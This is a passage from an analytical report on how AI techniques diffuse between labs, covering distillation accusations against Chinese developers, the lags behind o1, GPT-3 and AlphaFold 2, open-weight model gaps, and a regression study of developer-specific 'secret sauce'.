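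Scale alone is weak evidence for that claim. Ten billion tokens would be less than 0.1% of the text on which DeepSeek pretrained V3. A small amount of data can have a large effect in post-training, as the Qwen students show, but those students began as capable models that Alibaba had pretrained. According to the advisory, MiniMax also used Claude Code for its own software development, which could have helped it build a model but is not distillation.

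Toner told the Senate in April that there was strong evidence Chinese companies distilled American models, but that distillation was unlikely to be the main reason they could follow American labs so quickly, let alone the only one. She considered several other factors at least as important, including the companies' own innovation. She said public information did not show how much distillation had helped. The agencies may have secret evidence she had not seen, and their advisory came five months after her testimony.

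Published Chinese research supports Toner. DeepSeek could not have copied latent attention from Claude's answers, nor could Moonshot have copied QK-Clip, its fix for unstable training. Anthropic made a more limited claim than the agencies did, saying that the Chinese labs' progress depended "in significant part" on abilities they had extracted from American models.

The advisory's timeline also conflicts with the models' release dates. It lists 12 American models from which DeepSeek supposedly distilled data between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, but at least eight of the 12 models came out after R1: Claude 3.7 in February 2025, previews of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash in the spring, Claude Sonnet 4 in May, Grok 4 in July, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in August, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. The last three also came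 out after the period the agencies gave.

The agencies may have meant later versions, since DeepSeek kept updating both models during 2025. But they don't say so in the advisory, which describes R1 as a model "released in early 2025". The original V3 and R1, which made DeepSeek famous, can't have been trained on the outputs of models that did not yet exist, but they could have been trained on those of older models on the list, such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

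Moonshot's part of the list has a different problem because it includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model. Training on that model's outputs is a normal use of it and hardly counts as extracting a secret.

The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. Such data may have cost little. At an assumed $15 per million tokens, 4 billion tokens would cost $60,000. If DeepSeek relied on American outputs, it saved far more by avoiding some of the research and training that made those outputs possible.

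### How the accused side has responded

DeepSeek says in the revised version of its R1 paper that V3's base model learned only from ordinary web pages and e-books, and that the company did not deliberately add synthetic data from OpenAI in the final phase of pretraining. It acknowledges that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from those models indirectly. This account covers only pretraining, so it does not rule out the use of American models later.

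This accidental copying makes it harder to tell from a model's style where its data came from. Some researchers compare the words and phrases that different models overuse. Epoch AI says this evidence could suggest that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Gemini's, but is unsure how much weight to give the evidence. It has also heard suggestions that Anthropic's models were trained on data from DeepSeek's models.

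DeepSeek also tested whether reinforcement learning could work without a teacher model's reasoning. It used a small Qwen mathematics model that Alibaba had released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI announced o1, the first reasoning model. After reinforcement learning, the model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version. The result is good evidence that DeepSeek's method can teach some reasoning without examples from o1, but it doesn't prove that R1 had no such help.

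*AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that when American officials accused Moonshot of distillation over Kimi K3 in July 2026, researchers outside the company said the evidence was lacking, and some pointed to the model's technical innovations. The Chinese government dismissed the wider American claims in September, according to *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (ABC News, 2026).

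Distillation could matter a great deal even if it isn't the core of Chinese development. The American think tank CNAS (2026) argues that Chinese developers keep the gains from each generation of American models they distil, even if their access is later blocked. CNAS is particularly worried that they could use the distilled models to speed up their own AI research, and notes that MiniMax says its M2.7 model helped with its own training. Such a speed-up would make distillation more valuable to a follower than its immediate effect on test scores suggests.

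### Why two leaders would gain less

Distillation mainly helps a weaker lab catch up with a stronger one. The results with R1 and Qwen come from a strong teacher and much weaker students, so they are weak evidence of how much two leading labs could learn from each other. If one leader were better at programming and the other at mathematics, each could improve in its weaker subject by training on the other's answers. They would learn much less from each other in subjects where they were equally good.

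A merger would make this exchange easier. The partners could ignore the terms of service that stop them from training on each other's outputs, and could use the hidden reasoning and full token probabilities of each other's models. They could also train a small model alongside a much larger one that is still being trained, as Meta did for some Llama 4 models. Epoch AI thinks an outsider would find that hard to copy. But the partners could also read each other's files, so they would rarely need to infer each other's methods from a model's answers.

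When a leading lab merges with a follower, distillation makes test scores a poor guide to how much know-how the two already share. A follower that trained its model on the leader's outputs may score almost as well while knowing little about how the leader built its own model. It could therefore learn much more from the leader's files and staff than the small gap in scores suggests.

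## How long a technique stays ahead of rivals

The diffusion lag is the time between when one lab first uses a technique and when a rival gets it working. The capability lag is the time until the rival has a model that scores as well as the first lab's. Outsiders usually measure the capability lag from models' scores and release dates, but they can rarely measure the diffusion lag because labs seldom reveal when they first got a technique working.

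These invented dates illustrate how the two lags can differ.

| Month | Event |
|---|---|
| January | The leader gets a new technique working |
| June | The leader releases a model that uses it |
| August | A rival gets the technique working |
| October | The rival starts a large training run |
| February | The rival releases a model that scores as well as the leader's June model |

The diffusion lag is seven months, from January to August, and the capability lag is eight, from June to February. If the rival had less compute, it might need several more months to match the June model, even though it already knew the technique. It might match many of that model's scores by September if it used distillation, without learning the technique.

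The capability lag also depends on when a lab can apply what it learns. A lab usually has to wait for its next model to use a new attention mechanism, but it can apply a new post-training method to a model it already has. DeepSeek released R1 only a month after V3, the model it was based on.

### What OpenAI disclosed with o1

OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. The announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), gave the basic idea. Large-scale reinforcement learning had taught the model to improve its chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. The model had learned to correct its mistakes, split hard steps into easier ones and try a new approach when the current one failed.

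Two graphs in the announcement may have been even more useful to competitors. One showed accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition rising steadily as OpenAI used more computation for reinforcement learning, and the other showed it rising as the model used more computation on each answer. On the 2024 problems, GPT-4o solved 9.3% on the first attempt, o1-preview 44.6% and the full o1 74.4%. A rival could conclude that the approach worked and would improve with more computation.

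OpenAI did not disclose o1's reinforcement learning algorithm, rewards, training problems or amount of compute. It published o1-preview's reasoning on a few sample problems, but showed customers only a summary of the model's reasoning. Its reasons included competitive advantage, user experience and the option of monitoring the model's unedited thoughts. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI wanted to stop others from training on o1's reasoning.

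### Who followed, and when

DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model ten weeks later, and Google, Moonshot, xAI and Anthropic had all followed by the end of February 2025.

| Lab | Reasoning model | Announced | Days after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | R1-Lite-Preview | 20 November 2024 | 69 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 19 December 2024 | 98 |
| DeepSeek | R1 | 20 January 2025 | 130 |
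| Moonshot | Kimi k1.5 | 20 January 2025 | 130 |
| xAI | Grok 3 mini | 19 February 2025 | 160 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 165 |

According to Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, R1 scored as well on a combined index of tests as the best closed model available 130 days earlier. OpenAI released o1-preview that day, so R1 lagged o1-preview in capability by a little over four months.

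The labs may have had working versions well before these dates. Anson Ho of Epoch AI heard a rumour, which he found plausible, that Anthropic had reproduced the technique within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. If the rumour is true, Anthropic took another five months to release a reasoning model. Anthropic would still have been more than two weeks behind OpenAI, which had probably finished developing o1 some time before announcing it.

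### How DeepSeek built R1

DeepSeek explained its method in the paper that accompanied R1. It first trained V3's base model with reinforcement learning alone, mostly on questions whose answers a program could check, such as mathematics and programming problems. The model earned rewards for a correct final answer and for reasoning in the required format. DeepSeek gave it no worked examples and did not grade individual steps. The resulting model, R1-Zero, still learned to write longer solutions and to go back over its own work.

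R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. So for R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of readable solutions, then alternated between reinforcement learning and more fine-tuning.

The paper also describes two approaches that failed. In one, a second model scored each step of a solution. In the other, Monte Carlo tree search, the system explored many possible continuations of a solution, as a chess program explores moves. OpenAI's announcement had not ruled out either approach, so a lab trying to reproduce o1 could have spent months on them. DeepSeek cautioned that its failures did not prove the approaches could never work.

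R1 seems to have been partly imitation and partly independent invention. DeepSeek credited OpenAI with being the first to improve answers by making the model's reasoning longer. But DeepSeek had published GRPO, the algorithm behind R1, seven months before OpenAI released o1. Moonshot's Kimi k1.5 also used neither tree search nor scores for each step. OpenAI has not published enough about o1 to show how closely either method resembles its own.

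Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and offers a speculative figure of 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. Pretraining V3, R1's base model, took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations by the usual formula, which is most of R1's total. The figure for o1 assumes that OpenAI started from GPT-4o and used relatively little compute in post-training. The tenfold difference therefore mainly reflects the compute used to train the two base models and is weak evidence of how much compute the new reasoning technique needs.

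### How knowing that something is possible helps

A rival's success can make a risky project look worthwhile. Suppose a project would cost $10 million and be worth $50 million if it worked. A lab that gives it a 10% chance of success expects to get back $5 million, so it turns the project down. After a competitor demonstrates the result, the lab might raise its estimate to 60%, which makes the expected return $30 million. It would also have more reason to keep going after early failures.

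Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect, because several athletes ran a mile in under four minutes soon after Roger Bannister first did it in 1954. It could make techniques spread especially fast, because several labs start working on the same problem at once.

The Soviet atomic bomb project is an older example. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* describes how the US government published the Smyth Report, an official account of its bomb project, five days after bombing Hiroshima. Soviet engineers used it as a checklist of problems to solve when separating isotopes. They could also guess from its omissions which methods probably didn't work.

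General Leslie Groves, who directed the American atomic bomb project, cared most about protecting advanced technical details. His critics thought the general outline would save a competitor more time, and the historian Michael Gordin considers them "more right than wrong". We can't isolate the value of the outline in this case, because spies also gave the Soviet Union about 10,000 pages of technical material. Even without spying, the Soviet Union could probably have built a bomb within a few years.

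The Soviet scientists also needed to trust what they had learned. Two spies separately supplied the plutonium bomb design, which reassured the scientists that it would work and wasn't American disinformation. A lab that releases a product gives its competitors similar reassurance, because they can test the product themselves.

If rivals mainly need to know that something is possible, tighter security at the leading lab will do little to slow them down once the product is out. The lab could delay imitation only by keeping the model itself secret, but then it couldn't sell the model.

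### Copying GPT-3

OpenAI published much more about GPT-3 than about o1, but GPT-3 took longer to copy. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a series of case studies by Ben Cottier, traces GPT-3's spread after OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper in May 2020. DeepMind finished training a better model, Gopher, seven months later. Meta took 23 months to publish OPT-175B, the first successful deliberate replication of GPT-3. The independent research group EleutherAI had also tried but produced a smaller, weaker model.

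Cottier concluded that compute was the main obstacle for most organisations, followed by a shortage of engineers who could train such large models. Algorithms were a much smaller obstacle, because most of the relevant insights were public. DeepMind and Google already had the compute, engineers and data they needed. They seem to have been held back mainly by not yet appreciating how useful such models were and how predictably they improved with size, both of which GPT-3 provided evidence for.

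Copying also became cheaper while Meta waited, as Cottier's estimates indicate.

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| All compute, including experiments | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

These figures are uncertain, and GPT-3's total cost could be anywhere from $15 million to $130 million. Part of the saving came from newer chips that could be up to six times as efficient. Published advice and open-source software for large training runs had also made the engineering easier. A long capability lag can therefore be partly a choice, since a follower that waits may pay much less.

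The lag also depends on the date it is measured from. Cottier's best guess is that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 in October 2019, seven months before it published the paper. Measured from October 2019, DeepMind's lag was 14 months instead of seven.

Some of DeepMind's work was independent. Geoffrey Irving, one of Gopher's developers, told Cottier that the team had started scaling up language models before GPT-3 came out, though its release gave the effort an extra push within the company. Cottier estimated that if OpenAI had not published GPT-3 and the scaling research behind it, another lab would have made an equivalent discovery about six months later, with a 90% interval of one to 18 months. On that estimate, secrecy could have delayed OpenAI's rivals, but probably not for many years.

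### Copying AlphaFold 2

Academic researchers came close to matching DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 before the company published its full method. DeepMind presented the results in late 2020 and described the design in general terms. Epoch AI reports that a small team produced a similar system, RoseTTAFold, within seven months. The two groups' papers came out on the same day, 15 July 2021.

The academics knew that AlphaFold 2 used attention to compare the sequences of related proteins, predicted a structure directly from them, and handled three-dimensional shapes in a way that did not depend on how a protein was rotated. They did not know the exact architecture, loss functions or training techniques.

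RoseTTAFold, an academic system built on the same general idea as DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, averaged about 80% on a measure of how closely predicted structures match real ones. AlphaFold 2 averaged about 90%. Details DeepMind hadn't disclosed probably explain some of the gap, though the academics may also have used only about half as much compute.

### How fast other industries' technology leaked

The economist Edwin Mansfield surveyed 100 American firms for *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985). Rivals generally knew about a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months. Details of how the product or process worked generally leaked within about a year. AI labs worry about many of the same channels today, including departing employees, informal contact between engineers, suppliers and reverse engineering.

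Mansfield measured when rivals had the information, and building a working version would have taken them longer. Reasoning models spread quickly by comparison, with several labs releasing their own within six months of OpenAI's announcement of o1, although OpenAI must have begun developing o1 well before announcing it.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight models offer the best evidence of current capability lags, because their release dates and scores are public. For each one, Raschka looked for the first day a publicly available closed model reached the same score on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

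| Open-weight model | Days behind when the weights came out | Days behind on 3 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 71 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 | – |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 95 | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 64 | 93 |
| Ergo (Amazon) | 175 | 177 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached about three months earlier. Its lag grew by 29 days after release only because no better open-weight model came out in that time. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, scored 323 and was about six months behind. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

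The lag varies with the test. Epoch AI found that it has averaged four months since January 2026 on Epoch's own general index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2025 estimate of about three months, and a lag of about seven months on a test of understanding furniture assembly from photographs.

Open-weight models are further behind in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found in October 2026 that the best open-weight model, Z.AI's GLM-5.3, performed as well as the leading closed models had six to seven months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute had estimated a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

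Public tests may make followers look closer to the leaders than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 tests and found that open models lagged by four to six months on tests with public questions, but by eight to ten months on tests with private ones. A lab can tune its model for public questions, or unintentionally train it on text that contains the answers. Private tests are probably a better guide to how a model would perform on unfamiliar work.

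Comparing released models can also understate how far rivals trail closed labs' internal models. OpenAI announced o3, its second generation of reasoning model, on 20 December 2024 but did not release it until 16 April 2025. Raschka's method would show no lag for a rival that matched o3 on its release day, even though OpenAI had demonstrated a version of it 117 days earlier. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the scores in his comparison earlier with private models, and recent reports suggest that some labs have much stronger models than the ones they sell.

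Counting from the release of Kimi K3's weights causes a smaller error in the other direction. It makes Moonshot itself look further behind than it was, because Moonshot sold access to the model before publishing the weights.

### Why copying doesn't erase a lead

Epoch AI concluded that a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute probably couldn't catch up by copying the leader's techniques. Even if the follower understood a new technique on the day the leader released a model, it might need three months to train its own, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. This delay matters most for pretraining.

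A lab that copies a technique also has to find out which parts of it matter and how to make them work at its own scale. Copying evidently doesn't remove most of this work, since MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use so much compute for experiments.

The leader can copy techniques too. If both labs adopt a technique that doubles their efficiency, a leader that had ten times as much effective compute as the follower still has ten times as much. To narrow the gap, a follower needs methods that help it more than they help the leader. Epoch AI thinks distillation helps followers more to some extent, but doubts that copying techniques does.

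Research on other industries supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI cites an estimate that a company's market value rises by 2 to 3% when other firms working on similar technology increase their research spending by 10%. Market value is a poor proxy for the performance of an AI model, but a benefit of that size would hardly make up for a tenfold shortage of compute.

A follower can nevertheless nearly match an older model with far less training compute. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scored 148 on Epoch AI's index, close to the 150 of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released almost six months earlier. Moonshot used about an eleventh as much training compute, although the figure for GPT-5 is speculative. Better algorithms, better data and distillation may all have contributed, but it's impossible to tell from the scores how much each did. Moonshot was still behind OpenAI, which by then had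 released GPT-5.2, with a score of almost 154.

Epoch AI's argument is about followers with much less compute, so it applies less to rivals such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which can all afford very large training runs and many experiments. If Anthropic did reproduce reasoning models in about two weeks, the basic technique can't have kept OpenAI ahead of Anthropic for long. OpenAI could still have stayed ahead by improving the technique faster or having better training problems.

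### Techniques that outsiders never noticed

GPT-3, AlphaFold 2 and o1 all attracted wide attention, so other researchers knew they were worth copying. A lab doesn't usually announce that it has found a better way to filter text or keep a training run stable. Its rivals may never learn of the method, in which case there is no copying for a case study to describe.

Counting only the techniques that outsiders know about could make the average technique seem to spread much faster than it does. Suppose a lab has ten valuable techniques. Rivals copy four after six months, while the other six stay private for three years. An outsider who knew only about the first four would estimate an average lag of six months, when the true average is two years.

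Secrecy can also make outsiders overestimate the lag. Two labs may discover the same method independently and both keep it private. People at OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly knew the Chinchilla rule before DeepMind published it. Anyone relying on published papers would have thought the two companies started using the rule later than they did, and might have credited DeepMind with a lead it didn't have.

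## How much performance still depends on private know-how

A lab can keep a technique private for years and gain little from it. To judge what private know-how is worth, researchers have to separate its effect from the effects of computing power and of methods that every lab uses. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026), a study from MIT, is the most direct attempt to do this. It uses data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 to estimate how much of the difference in their scores came from training compute and how much from the company that built them.

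### The regression

The scores come from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects, with a correction for lucky guesses. For compute, the researchers used the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. They fitted this equation:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀ C + δ + ν + ε,

where y is a model's score as a fraction and C is its training compute. The left-hand side is the log-odds of the score, which is 0 at 50%, 1.1 at 75% and 2.2 at 90%. Log-odds allow for the fact that the same improvement adds fewer percentage points when a score is already close to 0 or 100%.

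| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| β₀ | A constant that sets the starting level |
| β log₁₀ C | The effect of training compute |
| δ | How much better models from the same period do than models from the first period with equal compute ("shared progress") |
| ν | How much better one developer's models do than those of small developers with equal compute ("secret sauce") |
| ε | Whatever is left over for the individual model |

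Ten times as much compute added 0.79 to the log-odds, so the researchers could express any other effect as the increase in compute that would have raised the score by the same amount. For example, models from the last period (July 2024 to March 2025) had log-odds 0.69 higher than comparable models from the first, which ended in September 2023. Since 0.79 × log₁₀ 7.5 is about 0.69, shared progress had the same effect as using 7.5 times as much compute. For a model that scored 50%, an increase of 0.69 changes the odds from 1 to 1 to about 2 to 1, which raises the score to 67%.

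This figure doesn't give a steady annual rate, because the estimated gain was already 0.70 in the middle period and the regression showed no further shared progress after that.

The same conversion turns the developer effects into compute factors. The table gives some of them, all relative to small developers.

| Developer | Effect on log-odds | Standard error | Equivalent increase in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
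| Microsoft | 1.41 | 0.09 | 61-fold |
| xAI | 0.89 | 0.75 | 13-fold |
| OpenAI | 0.81 | 0.69 | 10-fold |
| Anthropic | 0.74 | 0.66 | 9-fold |
| Google | 0.63 | 0.20 | 6-fold |
| DeepSeek | 0.28 | 0.22 | 2.3-fold |

Microsoft's 61-fold efficiency advantage comes from comparing a large company's mostly small models with those of small developers. The estimates for xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic are too uncertain to show whether those companies have any advantage. A rough 95% interval for OpenAI runs from a fifth of small developers' efficiency to about 550 times as much.

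### Why compute dominates at the frontier

Mertens and colleagues used a Shapley decomposition to estimate how much each factor contributed to differences in scores. This method adds the factors to the regression in every possible order and averages how much each one improves the fit. Compute explained 32% of the variation in scores among all 809 models and 45% among the 122 from ten major developers. Developer effects explained 14 to 34%, depending on which models the researchers included, and shared progress explained 3 to 10%. The remaining 32 to 47% was specific to individual models.

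Shared progress accounts for a small fraction partly because the method explains only differences between models. A technique that every developer uses can't explain why one model scores higher than another, however much it helps them all.

At the frontier, the researchers compared the best model from the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 30.2%, with the best from the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 84.6%. That is an increase of 2.5 in log-odds, during which estimated compute grew about 5,000-fold.

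| Source of the change | Contribution to log-odds |
|---|---|
| More compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Developer effect | +0.3 |
| Individual model | −1.3 |

Compute alone could account for the whole improvement. The researchers attributed 77% of Llama's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's to compute, and they put the share at the frontier at 80 to 90%. GPT-4.5 has a negative entry because it was inefficient compared with OpenAI's other models.

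Know-how mattered much more for small models. Google's Flan-UL2 scored 16.6% on the test, and Nvidia's Minitron 4B later scored 18.0% with a fiftieth of the compute. Shared progress and the developer effect contributed about equally to that reduction.

Efficiency also varied widely within companies. After adjusting for developer and period, Mertens and colleagues found that a model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. A company evidently can't apply one secret method to every model it trains and get the same result. Some of its models are specialised, some are experiments, and some turn out badly.

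### Testing the study

Closed labs rarely publish the size of their models or training data, so the researchers took estimates for 16 models from the website LifeArchitect.ai. An error in GPT-4.5's compute would change the frontier result considerably. If OpenAI used a tenth of the estimated amount, the contribution of compute would fall from 2.9 to 2.1 and the model's own effect would rise from −1.3 to −0.5. Compute remained the main factor when the researchers reran the analysis without the LifeArchitect.ai estimates, but this left out large closed models, which matter most for a merger of leading labs.

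The results also depend on which models the regression includes. Among the 61 larger models from major developers, ten times as much compute added only 0.47 to the log-odds. At that rate, compute growth from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5 would account for about 1.7 of the 2.5 points, or roughly 70%. Shared progress among these models was equivalent to about 50 times as much compute, compared with 7.5 times in the full sample. Microsoft also fell behind OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in this smaller sample.

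In this smaller sample, OpenAI was about four times as efficient as Google and less than twice as efficient as Anthropic. This is closer to the comparison needed to assess a merger, though each estimate is based on few models and uncertain compute figures.

The researchers matched 770 of the 809 models to 211 base models, which other developers had often fine-tuned, so most of the models were not independent attempts to build a language model. A fine-tuned model inherited the compute of its base model, so a small developer's score may reflect its fine-tuning more than its ability to pretrain.

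"Secret sauce" is also a broad label that includes a company's datasets, engineering skill and teacher models as well as its techniques. For example, Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a larger model and then distilling the original into it. The compute that the study assigns to Minitron covers only about 100 billion tokens of training and excludes the larger model's training. A competitor that knew Nvidia's method would still have needed a good large model to start from.

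The advantage also doesn't have to be secret. DeepSeek published much of its method, but the regression would still count any advantage it had over small developers as secret sauce, even though those developers might have read the same papers and lacked the staff or money to use them.

The regression also gives each developer only one fixed effect, so it can't capture a discovery that changes a company's advantage midway through the period. Suppose a lab releases one model before a discovery that makes its models nine times as efficient, and one after. The regression would estimate a threefold advantage for the lab, so the first model would appear a third as efficient as expected and the second three times as efficient. Some of the 41-fold spread within companies may therefore be private know-how that they gained during the period.

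The equation also assumes that a developer's advantage is the same at every scale. Davidson notes that many techniques help more as training compute grows, so averaging over a large lab's small and large models might understate the value of its best methods.

Even the share that the study attributes to compute includes some know-how, because larger runs depended on the kind of design changes that Patel and Han describe. A lab that bought 5,000 times as many chips in 2023 couldn't simply have trained GPT-4.5 with Llama 2's methods. The knowledge needed to keep such a run stable appears in the regression as an effect of compute.

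The largest gap in the data is recent models and reasoning models. The data end in March 2025, and the main analysis leaves out ten reasoning models because the researchers didn't know how much compute those models used to answer questions. When the researchers included them, frontier progress depended less on compute, though compute was still the most important factor. Labs have invested heavily in reinforcement learning since March 2025, so the share of performance that depends on know-how could now be higher.

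### Equal efficiency with different secrets

Suppose two labs each train a model with 10²⁶ operations and both are three times as efficient as a small developer. Their scores match, so the regression gives them the same developer effect, whether they reached that efficiency with the same technique or with different ones.

| | Same threefold technique | Different threefold techniques |
|---|---|---|
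| Each lab's compute | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| Effective compute before they share techniques | 3 × 10²⁶ | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| Effective compute after they share techniques | 3 × 10²⁶ | Up to 9 × 10²⁶ |

If the labs use different techniques, each could become up to three times as efficient by learning the other's, without buying more chips, but they would gain nothing if they already used the same one. Comparing scores and compute can't distinguish these cases, so evidence that leading labs are about equally efficient doesn't show that they share their knowledge.

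The problem also affects the study's estimate of shared progress, because the term δ measures a rise in average efficiency, whatever its cause. If every lab had made a different discovery that tripled its efficiency in the same year, the regression would have recorded threefold "shared" progress, even though no lab had shared anything.

Two labs with different techniques would come closer to the full ninefold if those techniques combine well. Some techniques fix the same weakness, as Gundlach and colleagues found for a set of public improvements. But Patel and Han found that the benefits of better data and better model design were mostly independent in their small models. Adding the two effects together explained 88% of the variation in test scores. A lab with unusually good data and a rival with an unusually good architecture could therefore have much to offer each other, even if their models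 scored the same.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that within a few years, private algorithmic breakthroughs would matter more than a cluster of chips 10 or 100 times larger.

He estimated that compute efficiency was improving about 3.2-fold a year, or half an order of magnitude, with further gains from improvements after pretraining. If American labs could keep several years of such progress secret, a rival would need 10 to 100 times as much compute to match them. He also thought labs were about to run out of useful text, so a lab without new methods, such as reinforcement learning and synthetic data, would stop improving even if it had more chips.

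Aschenbrenner responded to the objection that open models were already good by arguing that, until a couple of years earlier, researchers had published almost everything, including the basic recipe for training a transformer on internet text. He said leading labs had since stopped publishing their advances and universities were contributing little, so he expected labs and countries to diverge.

He believed labs could protect their secrets if they tried. Perhaps only dozens of people at a lab needed to know the details required to implement a breakthrough. Several people told him that an employee could destroy a trading firm's advantage in an hour's conversation, yet trading firms had kept their strategies private. But he thought AI labs' security was so poor that China would obtain crucial breakthroughs within 12 to 24 months.

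If algorithmic efficiency grows 3.2-fold a year, a rival two years behind on every technique needs about ten times as much compute, and one four years behind needs about a hundred times as much. A rival six months behind needs only 1.8 times as much. Aschenbrenner's forecast therefore depends mostly on how long secrets last, and the public record since 2024 shows no gaps of several years. Reinforcement learning did become as important as he expected, but other labs released reasoning models within months of OpenAI. They may have copied the idea from a product, heard about it or already been working on it.

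He predicted that the gaps would be small if labs failed to keep their secrets, so the small gaps don't refute his forecast. But we would also expect small gaps if rivals could easily discover the same things themselves, in which case better security would have gained the leaders little.

### The case that labs have few secrets

Buck, writing on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, doubts that AI companies have much private know-how. His main evidence is that open-weight models aren't far behind closed ones, even though open-weight developers have less compute and worse data. If closed labs also had far better techniques, the gap should be larger.

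He adds that he knows of only a few important technical secrets from the past. Two were the Chinchilla rule and early work on reasoning models. A third was that scaling up reinforcement learning for agents would not by itself bring massive gains, which he thinks OpenAI's staff learned well before outsiders did. Knowing this could have saved a rival a lot of money. All three secrets are now fairly public, and he suspects that labs have fewer of them today.

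Buck acknowledges a weakness in his argument from open-weight models. Their developers probably used a lot of distillation, so the gap in capability understates how far behind their algorithms are.

Buck was also judging what matters for AI safety, while Aschenbrenner was concerned with competition. Like the MIT regression, Buck's comparison of open and closed models shows the performance gap between the labs, but not whether each has techniques the other lacks.

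The start-up Magic offers a possible counterexample. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), it reported matching the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the compute, for roughly $0.5 million. After scaling up tenfold, its model outperformed every public open base model on tests of how well a model predicts text. Magic keeps its recipe private, so if the results hold, a company with few chips would hold a very large secret.

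Part of the difference may come from the companies' different goals. Developers often train a model on far more text than would minimise training cost, because a smaller model with more training is cheaper to run. That raises DeepSeek's compute in the comparison. Good text prediction also doesn't guarantee a good product, because the base model still needs post-training. But if even a tenfold advantage holds up at larger scale, a frontier lab would gain more from Magic's recipe than from most published techniques.

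### OpenAI's pretraining record

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its successive base models, which labs almost never disclose. It reported the loss as log-perplexity. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that this is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, averaged over all the tokens. A lower number means better predictions.

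GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token.

Cotra and Denain, with their METR colleague Tom Cunningham, fitted two straight lines to the 13 models in the record. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. An improvement of 0.1 would take four and a half years at the earlier rate but takes less than eight months at the later one.

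OpenAI may have found powerful new pretraining methods that its rivals lack, or it may have used much more compute. OpenAI's chart plots the models only by date. Raschka wanted to see them plotted against training compute, which would help distinguish between these explanations.

In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, proposes a less dramatic explanation. OpenAI, gw argues, had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and could apply its accumulated improvements and the extra compute it had since acquired. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming together at once. The timing of the break in the trend roughly fits this explanation. If it is right, some of the sudden progress was OpenAI catching up to where it should have been, and its rivals might already have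 known how to avoid the same problem.

The years when loss stayed flat fit this explanation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress during that time came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. The exception was GPT-4.5, which was a larger model.

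The measurement is also open to doubt. OpenAI tested its models on a small sample of its own code, and Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact, though Mowshowitz himself thinks that unlikely. He also mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change, beginning with GPT-4o, in how its models split text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so such a change could hide real improvement in the earlier years. A lab that put more code into its training data would also do better on this test without improving as much at everything else.

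Progress on other measures of capability has not sped up in the same way. In a research note of 5 December, METR hypothesised that differences in how much models benefit from writing longer answers might explain the discrepancy, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

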